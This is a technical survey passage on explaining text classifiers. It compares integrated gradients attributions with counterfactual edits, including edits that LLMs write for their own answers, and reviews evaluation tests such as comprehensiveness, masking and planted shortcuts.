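The survey points out that the two aims conflict. Whether an edit changes the true label does not depend on the model, while a search for explanations should follow the model's behaviour. An editor that has to satisfy both aims will tend to make sensible edits, and so to miss the nonsensical cues that a model relies on.

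### Asking the model to edit its own input

A chatbot can write the counterfactual for its own answer. This is attractive because it needs no separate editor to guess what the model relies on and no access to gradients, only a conversation. In principle, the weights that produced the answer could also help predict how it would change.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy test such edits with a self-consistency check:

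1. Ask the model to classify a text.
2. Ask it to edit the text, with as few changes as possible, so that it would give a different answer.
3. Start a new conversation and ask it to classify the edited text.

The edit passes if the model, in a new conversation, gives the answer the edit was meant to produce. The conversation must be new because the earlier one contains that answer, and the model may simply repeat it. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, researchers asked models to rewrite school maths problems so that the answer would be a particular number. In a new conversation, Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, never gave the target number for its own rewritten problems, but it did so 86% of the time when the earlier conversation was still in its context.

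The 2024 paper ran the check on versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently on film reviews, but not on two sets of reading questions or a task of judging whether one text follows from another. Falcon did poorly on all four tasks. Rewording the prompts made little difference for the largest Llama 2 model, so the failures probably don't come from one particular phrasing.

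The results include only texts that the model had classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that mistook a positive review for a negative one could pass without changing a word when asked to make the review negative. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves out wrong answers, which are often the ones people most want explained.

Madsen and colleagues call an edit faithful if it passes the check, but "faithful" usually means more than that. Passing shows that the edit is valid, but a model could pass by rewriting the whole text, or by changing the degree and leaving "women's" alone. Passing also doesn't show that the model knows anything about itself. The 2024 paper acknowledges that a model could pass by imitating people both when it classifies the text and when it edits it. For example, a model that has learned that most people consider "dull" negative and "engaging" positive can flip its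 own label without any insight into how it works.

### Can a model find its own decision boundary?

Measuring over-editing properly requires knowing the smallest edit that would have changed the model's answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) could find that edit because they used texts built from only two to four facts. In one task, a model reads a person's age and education and decides whether they earn more than $50,000. The researchers ran the model on all 1,920 possible combinations and found the one nearest to the original that produced a different answer.

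They compared each edit's distance from the original with that of the nearest combination that worked. The distance is the average change in the facts, each measured as a share of its possible range. For example, a house might have three bedrooms, two bathrooms, two floors and 3,000 square feet. If 4,000 square feet would be just enough for the model to value it above $1.5 million, the smallest edit has a distance of about 0.03. Raising every fact to its maximum (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) gives a distance of 0.64, which overshoots by about 0.62.

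Models often made edits like this. When OpenAI's o3 had to raise a house's value past the threshold, it chose the maximum for every feature 46% of the time. Its edits changed its answer in every case on all three tasks, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. We learn almost nothing about where the model's decision boundary lies from an edit that sets every feature to its maximum.

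When the prompt asked for the smallest possible edit, the models instead tended to make edits too small to change the answer. On the income task, average validity across the seven models fell from 97% to 36%. The edits that still worked were close to the smallest possible, but no model found an exact smallest edit more than 32% of the time on any task. Failed edits are worse than excessive ones because they lead the reader to believe that a change would alter the answer when it wouldn't.

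Mayne and colleagues found that unstable answers were not the main cause of failed edits, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on incomes, where 91% of failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty with the distance calculation wasn't the main cause either, because reasoning models picked the closest of four options 98% to 100% of the time and still failed at the task. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to predict its own answer and wrote as if some other model were making the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

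### Are larger models better at this?

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. Kalyvas and colleagues, by contrast, report a rank correlation of 0.87 between model size and flip rate. They tested ten models on film reviews and on the task of judging whether one text follows from another. These are some of their flip rates with the basic prompt:

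| Model | Film reviews | Does one text follow from another? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

The two findings are compatible. Much of the improvement in the table comes from models that are very small by current standards, and Qwen hardly improves between 32 and 72 billion parameters. The open models that Mayne and colleagues tested all have 27 to 70 billion parameters, so their comparison leaves out the smaller models, where size matters most.

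The studies also measure different things. Kalyvas and colleagues measure whether an edit flips the label and how much of the original text it keeps. They acknowledge that they don't know the smallest edit that would have worked. Their high flip rates are compatible with the 36% on incomes, even though their prompt asks for minimal changes. Swapping "dull" for "engaging" changes few words but moves the text well past the boundary, whereas an income edit can raise a person's age by a single year. A model can therefore flip a label by changing few words, without having to locate its decision boundary.

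General knowledge also helps more with film reviews than with income prediction. Nearly everyone agrees on which words are positive, but you can't work out from general knowledge the exact age at which a given model will start to predict an income above $50,000. The correlation of 0.87 is good evidence that larger models within these two families write more edits that work on familiar tasks, but not that they can identify where their own predictions change.

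Other results on model size are mixed. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* reports that smaller models tend to do better, but in its main results the larger Llama model beats the smaller one on all six datasets. The larger Gemma model doesn't always beat the smaller one. On a task of judging how two sentences relate, the 9-billion-parameter version succeeded 91% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter version only 23%.

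That paper also uses a stricter definition of success. In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a box. The researchers then asked it to rewrite the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed one number, which made the correct answer 22, and in a new conversation it answered 26. Kalyvas and colleagues' definition would make this a success because the answer changed, but it fails the stricter one because the answer was not 25. Under the stricter definition, most models succeeded on fewer than 10% of the maths problems.

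Kalyvas and colleagues also tested a prompt that asks the model first to list the words behind its answer and then to change only those. They conclude that this makes edits look better to people but less faithful. Their figures are less clear, since the flip rate was higher than with the basic prompt in 11 of 20 cases. It was lower in all six cases with Qwen models of 14 billion parameters or more, so the extra step may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

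### Can training help?

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) describes training models to write better edits. For each text, the researchers used occlusion, which hides one word at a time, to find the word with the largest effect on the model's answer. They had the model replace that word with one that suited its second most likely answer. They then trained the model to give the edited text as its own counterfactual.

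The test allowed only one changed word, so a model couldn't pass by rewriting everything. For the larger of two models, with 13 billion parameters, the results were:

| Task | Flip rate before training | Flip rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of social media posts | 30% | 60% |
| News topics | 5% | 42% |
| How two sentences relate | 24% | 19% |

Training the same model on the correct labels instead of counterfactuals didn't help, so the gains don't simply come from practice at classification. But these gains carried over poorly to tasks the model hadn't trained on, which suggests that it learned which words to swap on a particular task more than how to predict its own behaviour.

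In a sample of the social media posts, only 44% of the edits constructed as training examples changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer. Some posts may have no one-word edit that changes the answer. Doi and colleagues didn't measure how many, so a flip rate of 60% could be close to the best possible or far below it.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training aimed more directly at the missing skill, predicting how one's own answer would change. Both trained models did substantially better than the original model in a setting that differed from their training, where researchers plant a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and check whether removing it changes the model's answer. A model that predicted these changes well could reject many failed edits before showing them to anyone. Finding the smallest edit would still be harder than judging someone else's,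 and when the model can be run again, a new run is more reliable than the model's prediction.

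## Do the two methods pick out the same words, and can they be combined?

Suppose that a film review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and that either word is enough for a classifier to label it negative. Let a and b be 1 if the words are present and 0 if they are absent, and let the score for "negative" be

$$F = a + b - ab$$

The classifier labels the review negative if F is at least 0.5. When both words are present, F is 1, and IG with the baseline (0, 0) gives each word a score of ½. But deleting only "awful" or only "terrible" leaves F at 1, so a counterfactual edit has to change both.

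Compare a second classifier that needs both words, with the score ab:

| | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| IG score of each word | ½ | ½ |
| Score after deleting one word | 1 | 0 |
| Score after deleting both words | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest edit that changes the label | Both words | One word |

A word is necessary if changing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it preserves the output whatever happens to the other words. Each of the two words is sufficient but not necessary in the first classifier, and necessary but not sufficient in the second.

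IG can't tell the two cases apart because its score mixes both properties. For these functions, the IG score of "awful" is

$$\tfrac12\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

The first bracket is what "awful" does on its own, which is a matter of sufficiency. The second is what the full review loses without it, which is a matter of necessity. The brackets are 1 and 0 for the first classifier, and 0 and 1 for the second. (Integrated Hessians does separate them, with an interaction of −¼ in the first and +¼ in the second.)

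The same expression is the Shapley value for two words. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, prove a more general version of this link. They measure the sufficiency of a set of features by keeping those features, drawing the rest at random and checking how often the output stays the same. A feature's Shapley value is the average increase in sufficiency from adding it to a set. They recommend reporting the smallest sufficient sets directly, because an average over all sets doesn't show which sets matter.

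### Other reasons for disagreement

IG can give a score of zero to a word that a counterfactual changes. In the toy model, with the neutral phrase (1, 0) as the baseline, "good" in "not good" scores 0, but replacing it with "bad" raises the output from −2 to 2 and changes the label. The score is 0 because a more positive sentiment word raises the output on the first half of IG's path and lowers it on the second half, and the two effects cancel.

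A third source of disagreement is the classifier's threshold. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a system that says yes if

$$0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \ge 0.5$$

When both inputs are 1, the total is 0.55, and IG with a zero baseline gives x₁ a score of 0.45 and x₂ a score of 0.1. Although x₁ scores much higher, setting either input to zero changes the answer, because the total is only just above the threshold. If the threshold were 0.2, only removing x₁ would change the answer. If it were 0.05, removing either input alone would leave the answer the same. The IG scores are the same in all three cases because they are calculated from the total, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

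The disagreement has limits, at least between counterfactuals and sufficient sets. An edit that leaves a sufficient set of words intact can't change the answer, so every valid counterfactual has to change at least one word in every sufficient set. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites a proof by Ignatiev and colleagues that, for models expressed in formal logic, each kind of minimal set can be found from the other in this way. For the review, the sufficient sets are "awful" alone and "terrible" alone, so a counterfactual has to change both words.

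IG's highest-scoring words have no such guarantee, because IG doesn't look for sufficient sets. Strictly sufficient sets are also rare in real text. For example, almost any classifier will label a review containing "awful" positive if it also contains enough praise. The 2024 paper therefore uses a softer definition, in which a set is sufficient if the output stays close to the original on average when the remaining features take other values.

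### How much do they agree on real data?

Mothilal and colleagues used counterfactual searches to measure the necessity and sufficiency of features that attribution methods had ranked highly. To measure necessity, they let the search change only one top-ranked feature and recorded the share of the requested counterfactuals that it found. To measure sufficiency, they locked that feature, let the search change everything else, and recorded how far its success rate fell:

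$$\text{sufficiency} = \text{share found with all features free} - \text{share found with this one locked}$$

The researchers computed attributions with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. They generated counterfactuals with the method of Wachter and colleagues and with DiCE, which searches for several counterfactuals that differ from one another. They ran the tests on 200 cases from each of three datasets about income and credit. All the data were tabular and none of the attributions came from IG, so the results are only indirect evidence about IG and text.

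On the German credit data, which have 20 features, necessity was never above 50% for any of the three top-ranked features and was often below 30%. Searches that could change only the other 17 features succeeded almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero on two of the three datasets, meaning that locking the top feature hardly hindered the search.

Mothilal and colleagues conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. Their results support this, but the tests are hard to pass. A search that can change 17 features together has a large advantage over one that can change only one. The researchers also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per case. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so it can supply at most one of the eight, and its necessity can't exceed 12.5% even if changing it always changes the prediction.

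The order of the attribution scores was more useful than you would expect from these percentages. Features with higher scores generally had higher necessity, with one exception in the three datasets.

The researchers also turned the counterfactuals into importance scores by counting how often each feature changed. On the German credit data, DiCE's scores had a correlation below 0.25 with those from LIME and SHAP, and the correlation was sometimes negative. In 98% of cases, DiCE's top two features were the ones that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. The methods agreed much more on a loan dataset where one feature, the lender's own grade for the loan, dominated the predictions.

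Methods of the same kind also disagree, so the difference between attributions and counterfactuals doesn't explain all of this. On the German credit data, the two counterfactual methods, DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, agreed less with each other than the Wachter method did with LIME and SHAP. DiCE is designed to spread its changes over different features, which raises the counts of minor ones. On a hospital dataset with 222 features, LIME and SHAP, both attribution methods, were almost uncorrelated.

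### Necessity and sufficiency of words

A table has fixed columns, and it is clear what changing a value means. Changing a word requires choosing what to put in its place. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, adapted the two measures to text with an editor that fills gaps. Take "I hate women", which a classifier labels as hate speech:

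1. To measure the necessity of "women", hide sets of words that include it, fill the gaps, and record how often the label changes. One of the resulting texts might be "I hate surprises".
2. To measure its sufficiency, hide sets of other words instead, fill the gaps, and record how often the label stays the same.

Each word is involved in about 100 of these edited texts. The researchers trained the editor, a version of GPT-2, only on text labelled neutral. Otherwise it might write something hateful around the word "women", and the classifier's output would then reflect the editor's words.

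Balkır and colleagues computed necessity and sufficiency scores for six BERT classifiers on test sentences about women and Muslims. For one classifier, "Muslims" in "These Muslims disgust me so much" scored 1 on both. When the sentence was about women instead, the word "women" had a necessity of 0.99 but a sufficiency of only 0.3. Replacing the group's name would usually flip the label in both sentences, so a counterfactual would not distinguish them. Only the sufficiency score suggests that the classifier treats the word "Muslims" itself as a sign of hate.

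Two other classifiers, trained on different collections of abusive posts, show what a single attribution score can miss. These are the average scores for "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences, along with how often each classifier wrongly labelled neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims as abusive:

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP score | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Necessity | 0.65 | 0.83 |
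| Sufficiency | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| False alarms | 78% | 22% |

The SHAP scores are nearly equal, but the first classifier raises more than three times as many false alarms. The pattern holds across all twelve combinations of classifier and group in the paper's results, where the false-alarm rate correlates more strongly with sufficiency (0.95) than with SHAP (0.76).

Sufficiency had an advantage here because it measures almost the same thing as the false-alarm test. Both put the group's name among harmless words and check whether the classifier still labels the text abusive. Necessity is more useful for detecting a different error, labelling harsh language as abusive even when it targets no group. The classifier with the 78% false-alarm rate also had the lowest average necessity for the group names, and it labelled 37% of insults aimed at objects, such as vegetables, as abusive.

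Balkır and colleagues didn't test IG. IG also gives one number per word, so it can't separate necessity from sufficiency either, but we don't know how well its scores would have predicted the false alarms. The necessity and sufficiency measures also depend on the editor, which produced text of mixed quality that tended to get worse with more gaps. This matters most for sufficiency, where nearly the whole sentence may be new.

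### Using a counterfactual as IG's baseline

The first way to combine the methods is to use a counterfactual as the IG baseline. IG then explains why the model's output for the original text differs from its output for the edited text.

If the edit changes only one word, that word receives the whole change in the model's output. In the toy model, with the counterfactual "good" as the baseline for "not good", "not" gets all of the −4. Subtracting the model's outputs for the two texts gives the same number without an integral.

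IG is useful when an edit changes several words, because it divides the total change in score among them. Suppose an edit to a negative review changes its rating, an adjective and an article, and raises the classifier's score from −2 to 2. IG, going from the edited text to the original, might give the rating −3.4, the adjective −0.6 and the article 0. The adjective and article changes therefore seem the best ones to undo first. If the effects add up, undoing both lowers the score only to 1.4, so the classifier still labels the review positive, and changing the rating alone was enough to flip the label.

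When the changes in an edit interact, IG scores can't show which of them were necessary. In the opening example, if the baseline is the text without "awful" and "terrible", each word scores ½ whether the edit needed both deletions or only one. The scores can still help in choosing which changes to undo first, and running the classifier on the result shows whether those changes were necessary. This could save a lot of work on a long edit, which has too many partial versions to test every one.

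A counterfactual baseline also makes the path less artificial, because every unchanged word keeps its real embedding throughout, but the edited words still pass through points that match no word. The two texts must have the same number of tokens, so a deletion needs a placeholder, such as a mask, and choosing that placeholder means choosing a baseline for the deleted tokens.

The result also depends on which counterfactual the analyst picks. "Not bad" is just as close to the original, but with it as the baseline, IG assigns the whole −4 to "good". Each attribution is correct for its own baseline, so an IG score of this kind means little unless the reader can also see the edited text.

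Related work scores the edits, though not necessarily with IG. The FitCF paper by Wang and colleagues cites a 2023 method by Milan Bhan and colleagues that identifies which tokens matter most for a generated counterfactual.

### Explaining one output against another

IG can also borrow the idea of a foil, the alternative answer in "why P rather than Q?" Instead of explaining the logit of the token that the model wrote, the analyst explains the difference between that logit and the logit of another token. By linearity, the scores for the difference are

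$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z_P - z_Q) = \mathrm{IG}_i(z_P) - \mathrm{IG}_i(z_Q)$$

Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and someone wants to know why it didn't write "is". With invented scores:

| Word | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| cabinet | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 |

The scores for "are" alone suggest that both nouns helped the model choose it. Both make a verb more likely at this point, but "cabinet" raises the score for "is" more than the score for "are". Only the difference between the two scores shows that "keys" favoured "are" over "is" and that "cabinet" did the opposite.

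Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig developed contrastive attribution for language models in 2022, using gradients and word removal instead of IG. Subtracting one token's logit from another's works just as well with IG, and the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities.

The result is still an attribution, not a counterfactual explanation, because it specifies another output but not an input that leads to it. The analyst can supply one by changing "keys" to "key" and using the edited text as the baseline. If the model now prefers "is", the difference in logits is positive for the original text and negative for the edited text, and the IG scores add up to the gap between these two values. The comparison then includes both the alternative output and the edit that produces it.

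### Do attributions help an editor?

A third combination uses attribution scores to choose which words an editor changes, much as MiCE uses gradients to choose its masks. FitCF does this by prompting a language model. It addresses a weakness in FIZLE, where the language model names the important words itself. When Wang and colleagues ran FIZLE with Llama 3 8B on news articles, the model listed words that weren't in the article in 64.5% of cases.

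FitCF works as follows:

1. Compute attribution scores for a BERT classifier's prediction, using IG, plain gradients, LIME or SHAP, and list the highest-scoring words.
2. Group the texts in the dataset by meaning and select typical texts from each group.
3. Prompt the language model to edit each of these texts, giving it the text, BERT's label and the list of important words.
4. Run BERT on the results and keep only the edits that change its label.
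5. Prompt the language model to edit the text of interest, giving it that text's important words and the successful edits as examples.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. These are the flip rates for the version with IG, using Qwen2.5 72B as the editor:

| Version | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FitCF | 42.0% | 95.0% |
| Without the important words | 37.5% | 95.0% |
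| Half as many examples | 15.5% | 93.5% |
| Without checking the examples on BERT | 40.5% | 94.5% |

On news, halving the number of examples hurt results far more than dropping the important words. On film reviews, dropping the words didn't change the flip rate. Even the gain of 4.5 percentage points from including them on news is doubtful. When the researchers repeated the test without important words for all four attribution methods, the flip rates ranged from 37.0% to 41.5%. If the prompts contained no important words, the choice of attribution method shouldn't have mattered, so a difference of that size could be noise. If the words were missing only from the examples, the test doesn't measure their full contribution.

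Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the faithfulness of the attribution scores and the quality of the edits. But they compared only four attribution methods, and two rankings of four items match perfectly by chance once in 24 times. They also compared several rankings, which makes a chance match more likely. The relationship was reversed in one setting, Qwen2.5 72B on news, where plain gradients did worst on a test that removes the highest-scoring words but led to the highest flip rate, 77.0%, compared with 42.0% for IG. The edits guided by gradients were also about three times as large, which probably raised their flip rate.

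The paper concludes that LIME and IG produce the most faithful scores, but its faithfulness results favour LIME and SHAP. The paper also used Qwen rather than BERT to test whether the final edits changed the label, so even a clear gain for IG would not have shown that IG had found the words BERT relied on.

iFlip is better suited to answering that question, because the classifier being explained judges every edit. If the first edit fails, the language model gets up to five more attempts, each with feedback. For feedback based on attribution, Wang and colleagues used SHAP, LIME, gradient times input and AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through a transformer. They didn't include IG.

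They also gave the editor deliberately poor feedback, consisting of random words or the words with the lowest attribution scores. These are the flip rates with OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, as the editor. The rows for highest- and lowest-scoring words are averages over the four attribution methods:

| Feedback | News topics | SNLI, editing the first sentence | SNLI, editing the second sentence |
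|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Random words | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Lowest-scoring words | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Highest-scoring words | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| The classifier's confidence | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

Random words did better than the highest-scoring words in two of the three columns, in one case by eight percentage points. The highest-scoring words beat the lowest-scoring ones by only about one point. Much of the benefit may come from giving the language model any list of words, which leads to a different attempt. Adding film reviews to the table would show little more, because the editor averaged only 0.13 extra attempts per review and so rarely received feedback.

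Some evidence favours the attributions. Across the tests, feedback with the highest-scoring words led to edits about 11% smaller than feedback with the lowest-scoring words. Someone who wants a concise explanation may care more about smaller edits than about one extra point in the flip rate.

Wang and colleagues observed that the language models doing the editing often ignored the listed words and rephrased whole sentences, so the weak results don't show that the attributions were unfaithful. A fairer test would let them change only the listed words, and would compare lists from IG with random lists of the same length.

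Restricting the editor in this way would also give it IG's blind spots. With (1, 0) as the baseline in the toy model, "good" scores 0, so an editor that could change only words with nonzero scores would never replace "good" with "bad". In the review with "awful" and "terrible", an editor limited to the single highest-scoring word would fail to change the prediction whichever of the two it replaced, and someone might wrongly conclude that the prediction didn't depend on either word.

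## Which automatic tests allow a comparison, and what do they show?

Researchers usually test attribution methods by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the model's output changes. They usually test counterfactual edits by counting how many change the label. No published study seems to apply the same test to both IG and generated text counterfactuals, so the evidence for choosing between them is mostly indirect.

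| Test | What it measures | Can it score attributions? | Can it score counterfactual edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing words | How much the output depends on the top-ranked words | Yes | Only as a list of changed words |
| Planting a shortcut | Whether an explanation finds words known to decide the label | Yes | In principle |
| Predicting behaviour | Whether an explanation tells us how the model will treat edited texts | Yes, with a rule for reading the scores | In principle |
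| Refilling words | Whether an editor can change the label by rewriting the top-ranked words | Yes | Yes, if both use the same editor |
| Measuring concept effects | How well an explanation predicts the effect of changing one aspect of a text | Only with an extra rule | Yes |

### Removing the top-ranked words

The two standard measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by Jay DeYoung and colleagues. Let x be a text, y the label that the model gives it, and r the words that an explanation ranks highest. Then

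$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

where x∖r is the text without the words in r. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the model loses confidence when the words go. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the model stays confident when only those words remain. Researchers usually average both measures over several sizes of r.

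The review with "awful" and "terrible" shows how the measures behave. IG gives each word a score of ½, both for the classifier that needs only one of the words and for the one that needs both. If r contains just one of them, the results are:

| | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0 (worst) | 1 (best) |
| Sufficiency | 0 (best) | 1 (worst) |

The two words are interchangeable, so no other ranking of them could score better. The results differ only because the classifiers differ. Comprehensiveness is therefore useful for comparing two methods on the same model and texts, but a score of 0.3 isn't good or bad in itself.

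Both measures also use only how the words rank by score, so they don't test completeness. Doubling every IG score, or raising the top word's share of the total from 30% to 90%, wouldn't change the result if the ranking stayed the same.

### Why a flip rate and a comprehensiveness score can't be ranked

Imagine that IG has a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and an editor has a flip rate of 0.90. The editor isn't ahead, because the two numbers measure different things. Take two reviews that a classifier labels positive, and mask the top-ranked word in each:

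| | Probability before | Probability after | Comprehensiveness | Label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | No |
| Second review | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Yes |

Comprehensiveness is four times as high for the first review, but only the second review's label changes. The two measures can therefore give conflicting results even for a single method.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, avoid this mismatch by using labels instead of probabilities. Their version of comprehensiveness measures how often the label changes as they mask more of the top-ranked words. This is a kind of flip rate, but it still isn't comparable to an editor's. Masking turns "I loved the movie" into "I [mask] the movie", which gives the classifier no evidence for a negative label, whereas an editor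 can replace "loved" with "hated".

An editor like MiCE also keeps trying edits and rerunning the classifier until the label changes, so its flip rate partly depends on how long it searches. IG produces its ranking without trying any edits.

One could instead convert the counterfactual by treating the words it changed as r and masking them, but this discards the replacements, which are half of the explanation. It also fails for an edit that only inserts "not", because it changes none of the original words and so leaves r empty.

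### Does the model still behave normally when words are missing?

If a model's confidence falls after words are masked, the words may have mattered, or the model may be responding oddly to damaged text. The second possibility is more of a concern for next-token models because, unlike BERT, they normally aren't trained on text containing mask tokens.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual the damaged texts are. They used two versions of Google's Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned on each classification task and one trained to follow instructions in general. They first recorded how improbable each model found 200 original texts. They then called an altered text out-of-distribution if the model found it more improbable than 99% of the originals. These are the rates on SST-2, the short film-review sentences,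 when IG chose the words to replace:

| What replaces the words | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Unknown token | 3.4% | 99.3% |
| Nothing (deletion) | 1.4% | 77.4% |
| Text written by Pythia 1.4B | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Text written by Pythia 2.8B | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Text written by GPT-J 6B | 0.4% | 8.7% |

The objection to masking is very strong for the instruction-tuned model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that corrupted input matters much less for the fine-tuned model. They may be right, but fine-tuning on labels can damage a model's general ability to tell ordinary text from strange text, which could also explain the low rates.

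The out-of-distribution rate also depends on which words the attribution method picks. For the instruction-tuned model, 77.4% of texts were out-of-distribution after the researchers deleted the words IG picked, compared with 19.9% for gradient norm, which scores each word by the length of its gradient at the actual text. A deletion test on this model would therefore compare the two methods on very different kinds of text. A method could score higher on comprehensiveness by picking words whose absence makes a sentence ungrammatical.

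One remedy is to fine-tune the model on partly erased texts so that it learns to handle them. This takes a lot of computation, and the results describe the fine-tuned model instead of the original.

Another option is to damage the words only partly. Soft versions of the two measures randomly set some of the numbers in each embedding to zero, in proportion to the word's score. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for comparing attribution methods, uses these versions because earlier work had found complete removal inaccurate. Soft measures do take the sizes of the scores into account, but an embedding with half its numbers set to zero doesn't belong to any word, so the texts are still unnatural.

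Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used the soft measures to compare ten attribution methods on six language models. They report the logarithm of the ratio of each method's score to a random ranking's score, so a value above zero is better than random. IG was above zero for all six models on all three tasks. It averaged 0.48 for completing facts, 2.25 for recalling a related word after a distraction, and 1.78 for continuing biographies. Gradient times input, which needs no path, averaged slightly higher on all three, at 0.59, 2.40 and 2.04.

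The second set of averages is doubtful. For eight of the ten methods, including IG, the paper gives the same result to four decimal places for the Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. This is probably a copying error.

### When the test repeats the method

Occlusion scores a word by how far the output falls when that word is masked. Comprehensiveness measures the same drop when r contains a single word, so if both use the same replacement, no method can beat occlusion on this test for any model. Sequential IG has the same advantage because its scores before normalisation are also the effects of masking single words.

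The advantage is guaranteed only for one word. Add the word "slow" to the review, and let the probability of "negative" be

$$F = 0.6\,(a + b - ab) + 0.2\,s$$

where a, b and s are 1 if "awful", "terrible" and "slow" are present. The full review has a probability of 0.8. Masking "awful" or "terrible" alone changes nothing, so occlusion ranks "slow" first. IG with a zero baseline gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so it ranks "slow" last.

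| Words masked | Comprehensiveness of IG's ranking | Comprehensiveness of occlusion's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0 | 0.2 |
| Top two | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Occlusion scores better than IG when the test masks one word, but IG scores better when it masks two. Someone who chose how many words to mask after seeing the results could make either method look better.

A similar problem affects Noiser, the method that Ghasemi Madani and colleagues introduce. Noiser adds noise to each word's embedding, and the soft measures also disturb embeddings. Both then record how much the output's probability falls. Noiser's averages of 1.81, 5.07 and 5.58 were far above the other methods' averages, but some of that lead may come from this similarity.

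### Planting the right answer

Researchers can test attribution methods without removing any words if they already know which words decide the label. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues made sure they knew by planting a rule in the training data. They were motivated by a sentence from a film review in which four attribution methods disagreed about the word "eastwood". One ranked it highest, two ranked it lowest, and IG put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model was reacting to famous names would not have known which method to believe.

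The protocol works as follows:

1. Choose a rule, such as "the token #0 means negative and #1 means positive". These tokens don't occur in the original data.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens at random places and set the labels by the rule. The new texts add 20% to the dataset.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Run both on new texts in which the rule sets every label. If the first model gets nearly everything right and the second does no better than chance, the first must be using the planted tokens.
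5. Check how highly each attribution method ranks those tokens.

Bastings and colleagues used three rules. In the simplest, the single token described above determined the label. In the second, #0 and #1 determined the label only when another special token was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens, so #0 before #1 meant one label and the reverse order meant the other. They also scattered single tokens through ordinary texts without changing the labels, to keep the model from treating any text with a special token as a separate kind of input.

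The check in step 4 worked almost perfectly. Across three datasets and three rules, BERT models trained on the mixed data averaged 99.91% accuracy on the planted texts, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Step 5 has two measures. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the top k, where k is the number of tokens in the rule. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to go to find them all. If a method ranks #0 first and #1 fifth, its precision is ½ and its rank is 5. In a text of 22 tokens, a random order would have an average precision of 0.09 and an average rank of about 15.

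Bastings and colleagues tested eight versions of IG, which used either logits or probabilities, a zero or a mask-like baseline, and 100 or 1,000 steps. Across the methods tested, details like these could change performance considerably. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple rules, while a method that others had judged too simple worked very well for BERT. A test of IG therefore covers only the version tested, and a bad result may come from its settings.

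This is the best protocol for testing whether a method can reveal a known shortcut, because the right answer doesn't depend on any theory of importance. But it covers only rules about particular words, and real models also rely on grammar, position and combinations of meaning.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test counterfactual editors, but their models could be used to do so. An editor trained only on ordinary English would probably change "dull" to "engaging" and leave #0 alone, and the classifier's label would stay the same. Counting such cases would directly measure how often an editor misses an odd cue because of its training.

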